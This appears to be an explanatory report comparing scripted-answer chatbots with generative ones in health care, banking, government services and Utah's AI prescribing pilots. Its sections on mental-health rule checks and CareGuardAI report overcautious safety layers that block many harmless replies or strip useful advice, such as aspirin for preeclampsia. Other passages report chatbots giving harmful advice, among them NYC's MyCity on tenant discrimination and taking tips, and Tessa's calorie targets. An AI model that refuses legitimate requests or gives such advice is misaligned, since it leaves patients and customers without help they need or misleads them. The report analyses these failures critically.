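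Keeping the list current took a lot of work. VIRA started with 100 intents (Weeks, Sangha and colleagues, *Usability and Credibility of a COVID-19 Vaccine Chatbot*, 2023), and staff added more as users began to ask about boosters and the Omicron variant. *VIRA Receives Silver Anthem Award* (Johns Hopkins Bloomberg School of Public Health, 2023) describes weekly updates to the replies. Without them, an approved answer about who needed a booster could have become wrong when the guidelines changed.

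Weeks and colleagues surveyed 58 young adults and health workers. Most found VIRA easy to use and 78% disagreed that its replies were irrelevant, but only half agreed that it "understood me well". In interviews, health workers wanted more detailed replies that took account of what the user already knew. A set of 181 short answers can provide little of that detail or tailoring, and writing a version of each answer for every kind of user would multiply the experts' work.

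### Questions in mixed languages

VIRA's users wrote in English, but many people write to health services in a mixture of languages. Dey (2026), in *Understanding User Intent in Code-Mixed Sexual and Reproductive Health Queries*, tested how well language models sort such questions. The questions came from a chatbot that the Myna Mahila Foundation, a women's health charity, tried out with 488 women in poor areas of Mumbai. After the researchers removed near-duplicates, greetings and very short messages, 4,161 questions remained, mostly in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English in Latin letters. Two annotators sorted the questions into 8 topics and 40 subtopics, and the researchers then had 15 models do the same.

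The best, GPT-5, scored 0.784 on *hierarchical F1*, a measure that gives partial credit for getting the topic right but the subtopic wrong. Suppose the correct label is "pregnancy, infertility" and the model answers "pregnancy, abortion". One of the model's two labels is correct, so its precision is 0.5. It has also found one of the two correct labels, so its recall is 0.5. F1 combines the two as

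2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

which here is also 0.5. A fully correct answer scores 1, and one with the wrong topic scores 0. For the whole test, the calculation adds up the labels from all the questions first.

Because each answer has two labels, the result is roughly the average of two simpler figures. GPT-5 got the topic right for 88.6% of questions and both labels right for 68.3%. The second figure matters more for a system that sends approved answers, since an answer about abortion doesn't help a woman who asked about infertility, even if the topic label is right. If each subtopic had one answer, GPT-5 would have picked the wrong answer for nearly a third of the questions.

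That probably overstates the danger, because the annotators had a detailed manual while the models saw only the topic names, and some questions could reasonably go under more than one topic. For example, several models classified a question about whether Muslims accept family planning as religion rather than contraception. Models newer than GPT-5 would probably also do better.

Other mistakes were more serious. *Safaiya* literally means cleaning, but women also use it for abortion, and several models classified a question about it as hygiene. One woman used the phrase *bacha rukna*, which commonly means to conceive, when she wrote that she and her husband had been trying for a year to have a child. Some models treated it as a reference to preventing pregnancy. Another asked what happens when a woman has a "test tube" procedure, meaning in vitro fertilization. All six models that Dey examined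 in detail classified this as family planning or sterilization. A system built on any of them could have sent an accurate card about preventing pregnancy to a woman who was trying to conceive.

MomConnect could have similar problems. It sends its regular messages in 11 languages, but in early 2024 Verma and You still listed support for Zulu and Xhosa, two of the most widely spoken, as a goal for AAQ. Reach Digital Health doesn't break down its 83% or its 85% by language, so a service that worked well in English and badly in Zulu could have produced the same figures.

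## An Indian maternal-health chatbot that mixes expert templates with generated text

MATRI is a WhatsApp chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy, birth and newborn care in India. When a message suggests an emergency, it sends an expert-written template. For most other questions, a language model writes the reply. Jha, Jain and colleagues (2026) describe the system in *MATRI*. They built it with Nivi, a health technology company, and with experts from a nonprofit and a hospital.

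Nivi already ran a scripted service in English, Hindi and Assamese that sent women information suited to their stage of pregnancy. Users also typed questions that the script could not answer, and the researchers used 781 of these to test MATRI. Many were short, vague or mixed languages. A service like MomConnect would have needed an approved answer for every subject the questions covered.

### One message through the system

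One of the researchers' example messages is "Baby moving less than usual". Software first determines whether the user is pregnant, has recently given birth or is asking about a newborn. It looks for phrases such as "weeks pregnant" or "since delivery", but Nivi's records take priority. This message contains no such phrase, so if there is no record either, the software treats the woman as pregnant.

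The *router*, the part of MATRI that chooses between templates and generation, then checks for danger signs in two ways. It first uses written rules to search for set phrases. For reduced movement, the published examples include "fewer kicks" and "baby" followed by "not moving", neither of which appears here. The rules also ignore a danger sign if a word such as "no" or "without" appears up to 50 characters before it. They correctly ignore the bleeding in "I have no heavy bleeding", but taken literally they would also ignore it in "No appetite since yesterday and heavy bleeding".

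If no rule applies, the router translates the message into English and compares its embedding with those of 22 descriptions of emergency symptoms. A cosine similarity of 0.50 or more triggers an emergency template, and one between 0.30 and 0.50 triggers a template advising care the same day. If this message scored 0.42, the woman would receive the same-day template. The score measures how closely a message resembles a danger sign, not how dangerous the symptom is, so a vaguely worded emergency can get the milder template.

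If the message scored only 0.27, it would go on to open generation. Two searches, one by meaning and one by keyword, look for relevant passages in a collection of vetted guidelines. MATRI combines the two lists by giving each passage this score:

1/(60 + rank by meaning) + 1/(60 + rank by keyword)

A passage that ranks third by both meaning and keyword scores 2/63, or 0.0317. This is higher than the score of a passage that ranks first by meaning but tenth by keyword, which is 1/61 + 1/70, or 0.0307. Another model re-sorts the best passages, and the top seven go to the language model.

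The language model is instructed to answer only from these passages, to say when they aren't enough, and never to recommend a specific prescription. It must also start its reply with a label for an emergency, same-day care or neither. Software reads the label before the user sees anything, and if the label is for an emergency or same-day care, it sends a template instead of the reply. A woman can therefore still receive the right template if the router misses her urgent message. If the model also labels the message "neither", she receives text that no expert has read.

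Chatbots that rely on vetted guidelines can still give wrong answers. The German rheumatology chatbots that drew only on guidelines sometimes repeated outdated ones. *Development and Nationwide Multicentre Evaluation of Guideline-Grounded Large Language Model Chatbots* describes one reply that wrongly stated that no drug of a certain class was approved for a form of spinal arthritis. A language model rated all 6,291 answers and found major errors in 6.0% of them.

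### Different templates for the same symptom

The right template for a symptom depends partly on the stage, as these examples from MATRI's routing policy show.

| Symptom | Stage | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Fever, with poor feeding | Newborn | Emergency template |
| Fever, with a red or painful breast | After birth | Same-day template |
| Heavy bleeding | Pregnancy | Emergency template |
| Baby moving less | Pregnancy | Same-day template |
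| Mild back pain, no danger signs | Pregnancy | Generated answer |

Of the three emergency templates, the medical one tells the user to seek emergency care immediately and explains that the chatbot can't give emergency advice. The other two give helpline numbers for mental health crises and domestic violence. A same-day template may include a short generated note, so experts have not necessarily read the whole message.

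Experts can disagree about how to classify a symptom. Noora Health, a nonprofit whose nurses answer families' questions in India, treats reduced fetal movement as an emergency from the second trimester onward, as Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) explain in *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India*. A woman who sent the same message to both services could get different instructions, each based on rules that clinicians had approved.

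### Thirty-one missed cases

To test MATRI, experts wrote 150 patient profiles and decided whether each patient needed emergency care, same-day care or neither. The researchers turned the profiles into messages in three languages, which made 450 tests.

| | MATRI escalated | MATRI did not escalate |
|---|---|---|
| Patient needed care (270) | 239 | 31 |
| Patient did not need care (180) | 24 | 156 |

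MATRI's sensitivity, which the paper calls emergency recall, was 88.5%. An earlier version of the paper reported 86.7% for English. MATRI escalated 97% of immediate emergencies but only 80% of same-day cases. These percentages are consistent with MATRI missing 4 of 135 immediate emergencies and 27 of 135 same-day cases. Three of the four missed immediate emergencies were in Assamese and one was in Hindi.

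Another 14 immediate emergencies triggered the same-day template. They count as successes in the table because MATRI escalated them, but a woman with heavy bleeding could lose hours if the message tells her only to see someone that day. About 117 of the 135 immediate emergencies, or 87%, got the right template.

The 24 false alarms were 13.3% of the patients who needed no care. The team deliberately preferred false alarms to missed emergencies, but Jha and colleagues point out that false alarms cause anxiety and add to clinics' workload. They would also be more common in ordinary use, where most messages aren't urgent. If 50 of every 1,000 messages came from patients who needed care, the same rates would produce 44 correct escalations, 6 misses and about 127 false alarms.

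Real questions seem to trigger templates by mistake less often than the test questions did. At the test's rate of 13.3%, MATRI would have sent a template by mistake for about 100 of the 781 real questions, but it sent only 17 templates in total. Three experts agreed with 15 of these, including all four emergency templates, and considered the other two unnecessary refusals. Reviewing the templates could reveal only those sent by mistake. Any emergency MATRI missed would be among the other 764 questions, and the experts rated only 59 generated replies.

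To cover all 781, the researchers had another language model, Gemini Pro, score the replies from 1 (best) to 3. They compared versions of the chatbot with and without the guidelines and the emergency safeguards. Adding the safeguards to the version with guidelines improved its average score for correctness from 1.57 to 1.39 and for flagging emergencies from 1.22 to 1.12, but its completeness got slightly worse. The version with guidelines but no safeguards scored no better on correctness than the chatbot's language model alone (1.52).

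The safeguards also made replies less likely to be in the user's language, because the templates at first existed only in English. A woman who couldn't read English could therefore receive an approved emergency message she didn't understand.

These scores are only a rough guide. An early version of the judge agreed with experts just 68.3% of the time, partly because it marked down replies that admitted uncertainty and treated India-specific guidelines as errors. After the researchers improved it, its agreement with experts on correctness was 0.31, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.45 between the experts themselves.

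### When the router misses an emergency

A mistake by MATRI's router can do more harm than a bad match on MomConnect, where health professionals have read every card. If the router misses an emergency, the language model may write reassuring advice that no clinician would have approved. MATRI's worst-case harm is therefore the same as that of open generation, even though the system is supposed to answer the most dangerous messages with templates.

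In the test, the router missed most of the cases that needed care. MATRI escalated 263 messages, including false alarms, of which 103 came from the router and 160 from the language model's labels. Even if all 103 were correct, the router found only 38% of the 270 cases. The language model then caught 81% to 84% of the remaining cases, depending on which stage produced the false alarms.

MATRI thus relies mainly on the language model to detect emergencies, so replacing the model that writes the answers also replaces most of the emergency detection. The researchers tested MATRI with GPT-4-Turbo, but the live service launched in January 2026 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and its design lets the operators switch to newer models. The 88.5% figure doesn't apply to Gemini, which may well be better at spotting emergencies. The operators check the live service for safety failures every week. Changing the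 language model would have affected Woebot's safeguards less because a separate classifier screened messages before the language model saw them.

In February 2026 Nivi began randomly assigning new users to either MATRI or its older question-answering system, which sorted messages into intents as VIRA does. About 15,000 people in each group completed two weeks. Only about a fifth of each group sent any real messages, but MATRI's users sent 57% more overall. They also sent more messages about specific symptoms (0.38 per person compared with 0.24), which gives the service more chances to either catch or miss an emergency. The pilot measured how much people used the chatbot, so it can't show whether they got safer advice.

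### How often unrestricted models give unsafe answers

Templates are worth the false alarms only if generated answers are unsafe fairly often. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (Draelos et al., 2025), a physician-led study, evaluated 888 chatbot answers to 222 patient questions, some about women's health. It found 5% of Claude's answers unsafe, and 13% of those from GPT-4o and Llama 3. All of these models are now old. *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026), a medical journal editorial, describes chatbots that left out emergency precautions for miscarriage or recommended giving infants water.

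*A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice* found a similar rate in a narrower test, classifying 28 of 300 answers about diabetic nerve pain as unsafe or potentially unsafe. Six of these were major failures.

Newer models have not eliminated the problem. Klaus and MacCarthy (2026), in *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them*, cite results from NOHARM, a benchmark developed by a panel of 29 physicians. The share of answers that could cause severe harm ranged from 8.9% for GPT 5.5 to 24.5% for Llama 4 Maverick. The benchmark uses cases that primary care doctors referred to specialists, but Klaus and MacCarthy use the results to warn of the danger to patients who ask chatbots for advice. Those patients' questions are often simpler, though also vaguer.

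More than 80% of the severe errors in NOHARM were omissions, according to *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026). This favors MATRI's approach, since a template telling the user to seek emergency care prevents one of the most dangerous omissions, provided the system recognizes when to send it.

### Rules that clinicians can correct

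Noora Health gives its language model a smaller part in recognizing emergencies. Its nurses receive more than 50,000 medical questions a month, and software flags the ones that may be urgent. At first a language model decided which to flag, using a list of danger signs. In the new system, called TRACE, the language model identifies only the symptoms and details such as the trimester. Ordinary software then applies rules that clinicians wrote, initially 231 of them. For example, the rules treat burning urination in pregnancy as an emergency when it occurs with a fever, but not on its own.

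In a test on 427 real messages, 147 of them emergencies, the old system caught 83 emergencies. TRACE caught 119 but raised about 29 more false alarms. Most of the improvement came from writing the rules down. When Jagga and colleagues gave the same rules to the language model and let it make the decision, it caught 123 emergencies, which is not meaningfully different from TRACE's result.

Keeping the rules separate lets clinicians find and fix a mistake. TRACE missed a pregnant woman with a blood pressure of 167 because the rule covered only patients already enrolled as high-risk. Clinicians can widen such a rule without retesting the language model, and they have added 48 rules since TRACE went live in June 2026. But the rules can't help if the language model misses a symptom or the symptom isn't on its list.

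TRACE still missed 28 of the 147 emergencies. Some of these may have been borderline, since the two clinicians who labeled the messages agreed only 83% of the time. In live use, nurses marked 17.8% of TRACE's flags as false alarms, compared with 38% in the test. The live figure may be too low because nurses in a hurry don't always correct a wrong flag.

### Checking replies after the model writes them

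Rules can also apply to the reply itself. In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026) describe four rules for mental health chatbots, settled by two doctoral trainees in clinical psychology:

- If the user is in crisis or talking about self-harm, the reply must contain 988 or 911, the US crisis and emergency numbers.
- If the user's distress or impairment is at least moderate, the reply must suggest seeing a professional.
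- The reply must not give a dose or instructions for a medication it names.
- If the conversation is about self-harm or disordered eating, the reply must not give a numeric target or approve of the behavior.

The last rule covers both Tessa's calorie targets and its praise for "Don't eat".

A language model answers fifteen questions about the conversation, such as whether the reply names a medication, and a text search looks for 988 or 911. Ordinary software then applies the rules to these sixteen facts and either sends the reply, adds a referral or replaces the reply with a fixed message. The facts have only 393,216 valid combinations, so the researchers could have a computer check the rules for every one. They could not check the language model's fifteen answers this way, and those answers may be wrong.

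When the language model can't determine something, the software assumes the worst case. If it is unclear whether a user is in crisis, for example, the software assumes that they are. This caused many false alarms. The system wrongly flagged 39 (48.1%) of the 81 replies that did not break the crisis rule, while the same language model flagged 23 (28.4%) when it judged the replies directly. Both methods missed two of the 13 real violations. In a larger sample, the direct method also mistakenly called for a crisis number in 55 of the 65 replies that already contained one.

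Lyu and colleagues also tested the system on 500 prompts designed to reveal excessive caution. After they revised the rules and the questions they put to the language model, the share of blocked replies rose from 6.0% to 16.0%. They traced most of the increase to the new wording of the questions, which led the language model to give uncertain answers more often. Only 56 of the 500 replies passed unchanged, and the researchers conclude that the system is not ready for users. The clinicians had also not yet reviewed the fixed messages that replace blocked replies.

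### Scoring and rewriting replies

*CareGuardAI* (Nasarian, Neog and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for answering patients' questions that relies on language models at every stage. A small model sorts the question by type of risk and can ask about missing details, such as whether the user is pregnant. Software turns the result into instructions, such as not to prescribe, and GPT-4o-mini writes a reply. Another small model then scores the reply from 1 to 5 for medical risk and for made-up claims. The user sees the reply only if both scores are 2 or lower. Otherwise GPT-4o-mini rewrites it up to three times, and if it still fails, the system sends a refusal.

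On 466 risky questions, the share of replies with safety violations fell from 19.7% to 2.8%. Among prescription requests, it fell from 57.7% to 11.3%. These reductions came from the instructions, before any scoring or rewriting. In three tests of the whole system, no more than 1.1% of replies were rewritten.

The scoring may also have missed some violations. A rate of 2.8% means about 13 bad replies, but when the researchers ran the whole system on the same questions, it blocked only six and rewrote about one. A small language model scored 98.7% of replies as safe, and no clinician checked its scores.

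The paper's example shows how such a system can lower its violation rate by leaving out useful information. A woman who is six months pregnant asks whether she can take aspirin. Without the safeguards, GPT-4o-mini's reply is that she should consult her doctor and that low-dose aspirin may be recommended for women at risk of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Nasarian and colleagues classify this reply as high-risk, although they cite medical guidelines that recommend aspirin for such women. CareGuardAI's approved reply says only that aspirin is sometimes used in specific circumstances and carries risks, and refers her to her doctor or midwife. It doesn't mention preeclampsia, so a woman at risk wouldn't learn that aspirin might help her.

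## What bank customers meet when no scripted answer fits

Customers can ask Erica, the assistant in Bank of America's mobile app, for an account number or tell it to lock a missing card, and it replies only from a list of answers that the bank prepared in advance. Bank of America says that by October 2026 more than 24.2 million customers used Erica, and that it had handled 3.8 billion interactions since 2018. With that many users, even a rare gap in the list affects a lot of people, and some of them can lose money while they look for help.

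### How Erica answers

Bank of America's help page *Erica®, your virtual financial assistant, is here for you* explains that Erica works out what the customer wants and selects the best match from "a pre-defined set of answers". Erica uses no generative AI or large language models. *Inside Bank of America's 'build once' AI strategy* (Lazzaro, 2026) reports that the bank started with open-source software such as BERT, an early language model that interprets text but doesn't compose replies.

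Erica handled 200 to 250 intents at launch and now handles more than 700, according to CIO Dive. Bank of America's *A Decade of AI Innovation* (2025) instead describes a library of more than 700 responses, so it is unclear whether each intent has exactly one response.

Many intents start an action. American Banker's *How Bank of America's Erica does the work of 11,000 people* gives the example of a customer who asks to send Jorge $20 for last week's lunch. Erica finds Jorge among the customer's contacts, fills in the amount and the memo, and asks the customer to confirm. Erica is filling slots in a template, and if it picks the wrong Jorge, the customer can catch the mistake before any money moves.

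When a customer types a question, Erica shows a list of common questions to choose from. If none fits, it suggests related topics or offers a live chat, a phone call or an appointment. The employee who takes over receives the transcript, so the customer doesn't have to start again. The bank deliberately sends some subjects, such as a dead relative's estate, to employees. But as with VIRA's confidence threshold, the fallback works only if the software detects that it has no good answer.

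The list needs constant maintenance. In *What 3.2 Billion AI Conversations Taught Bank of America*, Jorge Camargo, the bank's head of digital platforms, told Marous that staff had made 85,000 changes since launch, or about 120 for each intent. The changes ranged from typo fixes to large new features. Camargo said that ordinary paperwork for so many changes "would have just killed anyone", so lawyers and compliance staff helped design the process from the start. An auditor would need to know which of the changes a person had approved.

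Some changes affect only which response Erica selects. During the Los Angeles wildfires, the bank set Erica to respond to mentions of the fires with existing information about its assistance program. It could do this quickly because staff had already reviewed the text.

Hari Gopalkrishnan, the bank's technology chief, told American Banker that even a language model that avoids hallucination 98% of the time is wrong too often for a bank. Camargo told CX Dive in August 2025 that "nothing generative goes in front of clients." But Bank of America (2026) announced in July that it had added generative AI to EricaAssist, a tool that more than 18,000 employees use. A customer who gives up on Erica and phones the bank may therefore hear an answer that a language model helped write, though an employee can correct it first. Erica itself may also change, since Camargo told Marous he was excited about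 the deeper conversations that large language models allow.

### What the bank's 98% measures

Bank of America says that more than 98% of users find the information they need, but its announcement doesn't explain how the bank knows what users needed. Forrester's *A Peek At Bank Of America’s AI Playbook* gives 98% as Erica's *containment rate*, the share of inquiries that software handles without passing them to a person.

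Containment doesn't measure whether customers find the information they wanted. A customer who gives up after four useless replies counts as contained because no employee got involved. The average interaction lasts 48 seconds, which could mean that people get answers quickly or that some of them give up quickly.

The failure rate for customers' questions also depends on what the bank counts as an interaction. About 60% of interactions begin with a notice from Erica, such as a warning that a subscription price is going up, rather than with a customer's question. If the 98% covers all interactions, and every failure involves a question, then 2 of every 40 questions would fail, or 5%. With nearly 200 million interactions a quarter, that would be about 4 million failed questions each quarter.

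CashPro Chat, the version for business customers, has a containment rate of only about 43%, perhaps because business questions are harder or because the bank counts them differently. A lower rate isn't always worse, since a customer reporting fraud, for example, may be better off with a person.

The research firm J.D. Power found in 2025 that customers were more satisfied with Bank of America's app than with any other national bank's, but that result covers the whole app, not just Erica. The bank also offers customers no generative assistant to compare with Erica, so its figures can't show which kind of chatbot leaves fewer people without an answer.

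### Loops and unrecognized disputes

In 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, reviewed complaints about financial companies' chatbots. Its report, *Chatbots in consumer finance*, describes customers stuck in "doom loops", in which a chatbot repeats the same unhelpful replies and offers no way to reach a person. These loops often start when a problem is beyond what the chatbot can handle, meaning that its set of responses has a gap and there is no working fallback.

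One person had received a collection notice for a debt they said they didn't owe. The company's chat feature kept telling them to log in, but they had no account. Another had a credit card payment due that day and expected a late fee because the virtual assistant "kept sending me in circles". A third couldn't refinance a mortgage because the lender couldn't get their credit report. The chatbot confirmed that the report was unfrozen, which the customer already knew, and in two weeks of phone calls they had not reached anyone who could find the real problem.

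The CFPB was especially worried about disputes, which banks have a legal duty to handle. A scripted chatbot may recognize a dispute only if the customer uses certain words. Someone who types "I never bought this" might get the date and amount of the purchase instead of a way to contest it. The reply would match the bank's records but be useless to a customer who says those records are wrong.

The complaints show how these failures happen but not how often. About 98 million people used a bank's chatbot in 2022, and satisfied customers rarely write to a regulator. The CFPB also removed the companies' names, so readers can't tell whether any complaint concerned Erica. One customer wrote that "agents" in a chat had twice promised to open a dispute, but those agents may have been human.

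Banks have a financial reason to make human agents hard to reach. The CFPB cites an estimate that a chatbot saves about $0.70 per interaction compared with an agent. But the CFPB doesn't recommend open generation as the solution, and it warns that language models can give customers false information.

The report was still on the CFPB's website in July 2026, but it never had legal force. According to one of its notes, it imposes no obligations and does not interpret any regulation. Banks' duties come from consumer finance laws, which apply whether a customer deals with a chatbot or a clerk.

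### How a harmless sentence can cost $500

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act sets deadlines for reporting a lost or stolen debit card. A customer who tells the bank within two business days of noticing the loss is liable for at most $50 of what a thief takes. After that, the limit rises to $500. If the customer doesn't report a fraudulent transfer within 60 days after the bank sends the statement showing it, liability is unlimited for later transfers that a report would have prevented.

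Suppose a woman notices on Monday that her card is missing and types "I think someone has my card" to her bank's chatbot. It replies, "You can see your recent transactions under Accounts." She looks, finds nothing unusual and decides to wait. A thief withdraws $100 on Tuesday and $600 on Thursday, and she phones the bank on Friday.

The two business days ended on Wednesday night. She is liable for $50 of Tuesday's withdrawal and all $600 of Thursday's, a total of $650, but the limit reduces this to $500. If the chatbot had connected her on Monday to someone who could block the card, she would have lost nothing.

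She might still get her money back. Under the rules that implement the act, a customer has given notice once she takes reasonable steps to inform the bank, even if no employee sees the message. Her words on Monday might qualify, but she would need a record of the conversation to prove it. Many banks also waive these losses by policy.

Erica can lock a missing card and order a new one, so it would probably handle the customer's message better if it matched her words to the right intent. The imaginary chatbot's sentence about recent transactions is true and suits thousands of customers, and it hurt this customer only by delaying her report. A bank could reduce the risk of such delays by ending every reply about cards or payments with a way to report fraud to a person. This line would be easy to write, but the bank would have to pay people to answer the reports.

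### Air Canada's wrong fare advice

A language model might have understood the woman's message better, but it could also have invented a bank policy. The ruling against Air Canada shows that false advice can cost a company money, although the chatbot in that case may not have been generative.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024) is a decision by a small claims tribunal in British Columbia. Jake Moffatt was booking a flight in November 2022 after his grandmother died. The airline's chatbot told him he could apply for the reduced bereavement fare after buying his ticket. It also directed him to the airline's page on bereavement travel (Hong and Foster, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149 (CanLII)*). Moffatt paid full fare and applied within a week, but the airline refused because it did not allow claims after travel.

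CTV News' *Air Canada's chatbot gave a B.C. man the wrong information* reports that Moffatt later sent the airline a screenshot. Air Canada admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but still refused the refund. The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages (Thompson, 2024).

Moffatt used the chatbot on November 11, 2022, almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the reply may well have come from a script. If it did, the airline was already using a fixed list, and a reviewer could have found the error by comparing the answer with the fare policy. If a model generated the reply, a fixed list would have prevented the error only if someone had checked the approved answer against the policy. With a list, Air Canada could also have corrected the answer for all customers with one edit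 when it received the screenshot.

### New York City's business chatbot

In 2023, New York City launched MyCity, a chatbot that used Microsoft's Azure AI to answer business owners' questions. Reporters from The Markup and THE CITY tested it in 2024 and found that it gave unlawful advice. According to VICE's *Zohran Mamdani Discontinues NYC's Troubled Chatbot*, it advised landlords on how to discriminate against tenants with Section 8 housing vouchers and told business owners that they could take some of their workers' tips.

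New York City officials knew about the Air Canada case. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) quotes Kevin Kim, the commissioner for small business services, telling a panel that such an error "can't happen to government" because the city could not risk losing people's trust even once. The chatbot was still online in April 2024, after the reporters had published their findings.

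Zohran Mamdani, who became mayor in January 2026, decided to end New York City's AI chatbot to help close a budget gap. He put its cost at around half a million dollars. The Markup's *Mamdani to Kill the NYC AI Chatbot* (2026) reports that building its foundations alone had cost nearly $600,000 and that the city had not yet set a date for removing it. VICE describes the chatbot as already discontinued.

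A fixed list would have helped more here than in Air Canada's case. "You may keep part of your workers' tips" is a content error, and any employment lawyer reading the list would have removed it. Selection errors would still have been possible. For example, employers may count tips toward the minimum wage in some New York jobs, and an owner who asked about keeping tips might take that accurate answer as permission.

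The list would also have had to cover a huge range of subjects. Camargo says 700 topics cover nearly everything customers ask a large bank, but a city's business owners need to know about housing, wages, food safety, licenses and much else. The answers also change with the law. For many of their questions, the only safe reply would have been the phone number of a city employee who knew the rules.

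## Utah's AI prescribing pilots and their closed lists of medicines

A doctor who writes a prescription picks a medicine from the list that pharmacies can supply and fills in slots for the dose, how often to take it and how much to dispense. An AI system can do the same, much as Erica picks an action and fills in the slots to send $20 to Jorge. A bank customer can see when the app has picked the wrong Jorge, but few patients can tell when a medicine is wrong for them. States normally let only licensed professionals choose prescription medicines.

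Utah has made temporary exceptions. In October 2025 it authorized an AI from the company Doctronic to renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines. Since October 2026 an AI from another company, Nolla Health, has issued first prescriptions for acne from a short list of treatments that go on the skin.

### Permission that depends on a list

According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can set aside a state rule for one company and one product, initially for up to 12 months, if the agency that enforces the rule also signs the agreement. The office can end the agreement at any time. Under its *Regulatory Relief Process*, staff can also attack a demonstration version of the product to look for faults before they sign.

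Doctronic's permission comes from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025. In it, Utah's licensing agency promises not to pursue the company, or the doctors whose names go on the renewals, for letting an AI authorize them. The promise holds only while Doctronic keeps to the agreement, which bars the AI from renewing any medicine that isn't on an attached list. If the AI renewed an unlisted medicine, such as an opioid, the state could treat that as unlicensed practice. Utah had already made restriction legally relevant when it exempted chatbots with only scripted output from its mental health rules.

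The office decides what to allow based on how much harm a wrong answer could do and how hard that harm would be to undo. So far it has excluded controlled substances, emergency care and unstable patients from every prescribing pilot.

### How Doctronic's AI renews a prescription

A patient proves her identity online and uploads a photo of her pill bottle or an old label. Software reads the name, medicine and dose, then checks them against Surescripts, a network that holds records of the prescriptions pharmacies have filled. The AI asks what the medicine is for and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent illness. If it judges a renewal appropriate, it sends the order to the pharmacy, marked as coming from an AI.

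The agreement lists 192 medicines, but the AI has far fewer choices for any one patient. It can only renew what a clinician has already prescribed, at the same dose, for 30, 60 or 90 days, or decline to. Even a selector that failed completely could not give a patient a medicine that no clinician had prescribed her, unless a label was forged or misread and the Surescripts check also missed it.

The AI must refer the case to a doctor if Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, if the patient's answers conflict or suggest a complication, or if the case falls outside clinical guidelines. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor. After a limited number of renewals, the patient must see a clinician. If a medicine isn't on the list, Doctronic connects the patient with a physician, according to its *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program*.

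The fallback is worse at the first step. If the software can't read the label or match the patient's name to it, the patient gets only a refusal and an email address for technical support, which doesn't do much for someone who has run out of heart medication.

Doctronic must log every decision and send the office a monthly report. The report gives how many renewals the AI accepted and refused, how often doctors agreed with it, and a random sample of cases. The company must also report complaints and any harm it learns of. An auditor could use the logs to work out who received which medicine and why. Harm is harder to trace, because a patient who ends up in the hospital may never tell Doctronic.

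Human review decreases over three phases. For the first 250 patients, a Utah doctor approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors review every renewal after it goes to the pharmacy. From then on, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

If those first 250 patients were spread evenly over 192 medicines, doctors would see about 1.3 patients per medicine. In practice, many patients would probably take the same few blood pressure or cholesterol tablets, and some medicines would not come up at all. The office later changed the rule to require 250 prescriptions for each group of medicines before that group can move to the second phase. If the groups are the nine classes in the agreement's list, doctors must approve 2,250 prescriptions before the AI can issue renewals by itself across the whole list. This is a much better test, because the AI could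 make good decisions about blood pressure tablets and still handle blood thinners badly.

### Vitamins and blood thinners on the same list

Doctronic's list includes vitamin E and melatonin, but also two blood thinners, apixaban and rivaroxaban. Renewing a blood thinner for someone with an undetected stomach bleed could kill them, whereas renewing a vitamin by mistake wastes a few dollars.

Utah-licensed doctors and pharmacists had several risky medicines removed from the list before launch. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) states that the list excludes medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. This is hard to reconcile with its mentions of kidney tests for metformin and liver tests for statins, both on the list. After members of Utah's medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns, the office proposed new safeguards for some of the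 remaining medicines.

| Medicine | Main concern | Proposed safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Flecainide, for irregular heartbeat | Can cause dangerous heart rhythms itself | Remove it from the list |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, against blood clots | Bleeding | Ask about signs of bleeding before each renewal; doctor's visit at about 90 days; current lab results on file |
| Prednisone and methylprednisolone, steroids | High blood sugar, weak bones, suppressed adrenal glands | No AI renewal of short courses; doctor's visit at 60 days for long-term prednisone, then every three months |
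| Chlorthalidone, a diuretic | Disturbed blood salts | Blood test within 30 days of the first renewal; doctor's visit at 90 days |

The office has since removed flecainide and a headache medicine containing butalbital, a sedative that can cause dependence. Removing one dangerous medicine can reduce the worst harm a prescription from the list could cause more than removing fifty vitamins would.

Shortening the list doesn't prevent selection errors among the medicines that remain. Lisinopril treats high blood pressure well but can seriously harm a fetus. If a woman taking it becomes pregnant, Surescripts will still show an ordinary prescription. Its records also leave out new diagnoses, lab results and a hospital doctor's decision to stop a medicine. The AI has to get this information from the patient, who may not know it or think to mention it. Doctronic's list also includes both apixaban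 and ibuprofen, which together raise the risk of bleeding, like the warfarin and ibuprofen on the imaginary pharmacy line.

Refusing to renew a prescription can also do harm. Many people take apixaban to prevent strokes, and they lose that protection within days of running out. A chatbot that declines to answer a question rarely creates a danger this immediate. A rule that requires lab results on file could prevent a dangerous renewal for one patient but leave another without a medicine she needs.

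The office cites an estimate that links about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States to people not taking medicines as prescribed. But people also skip medicines because of side effects, cost or forgetfulness, so easier renewals could prevent only some of those deaths.

### Nolla's shorter list for acne

KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that Nolla's patients buy a $4.99 subscription, provide basic health information and upload photos of their face in different lighting. The AI then recommends a treatment. According to the company's statement in ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the AI can choose only from treatment pathways approved beforehand.

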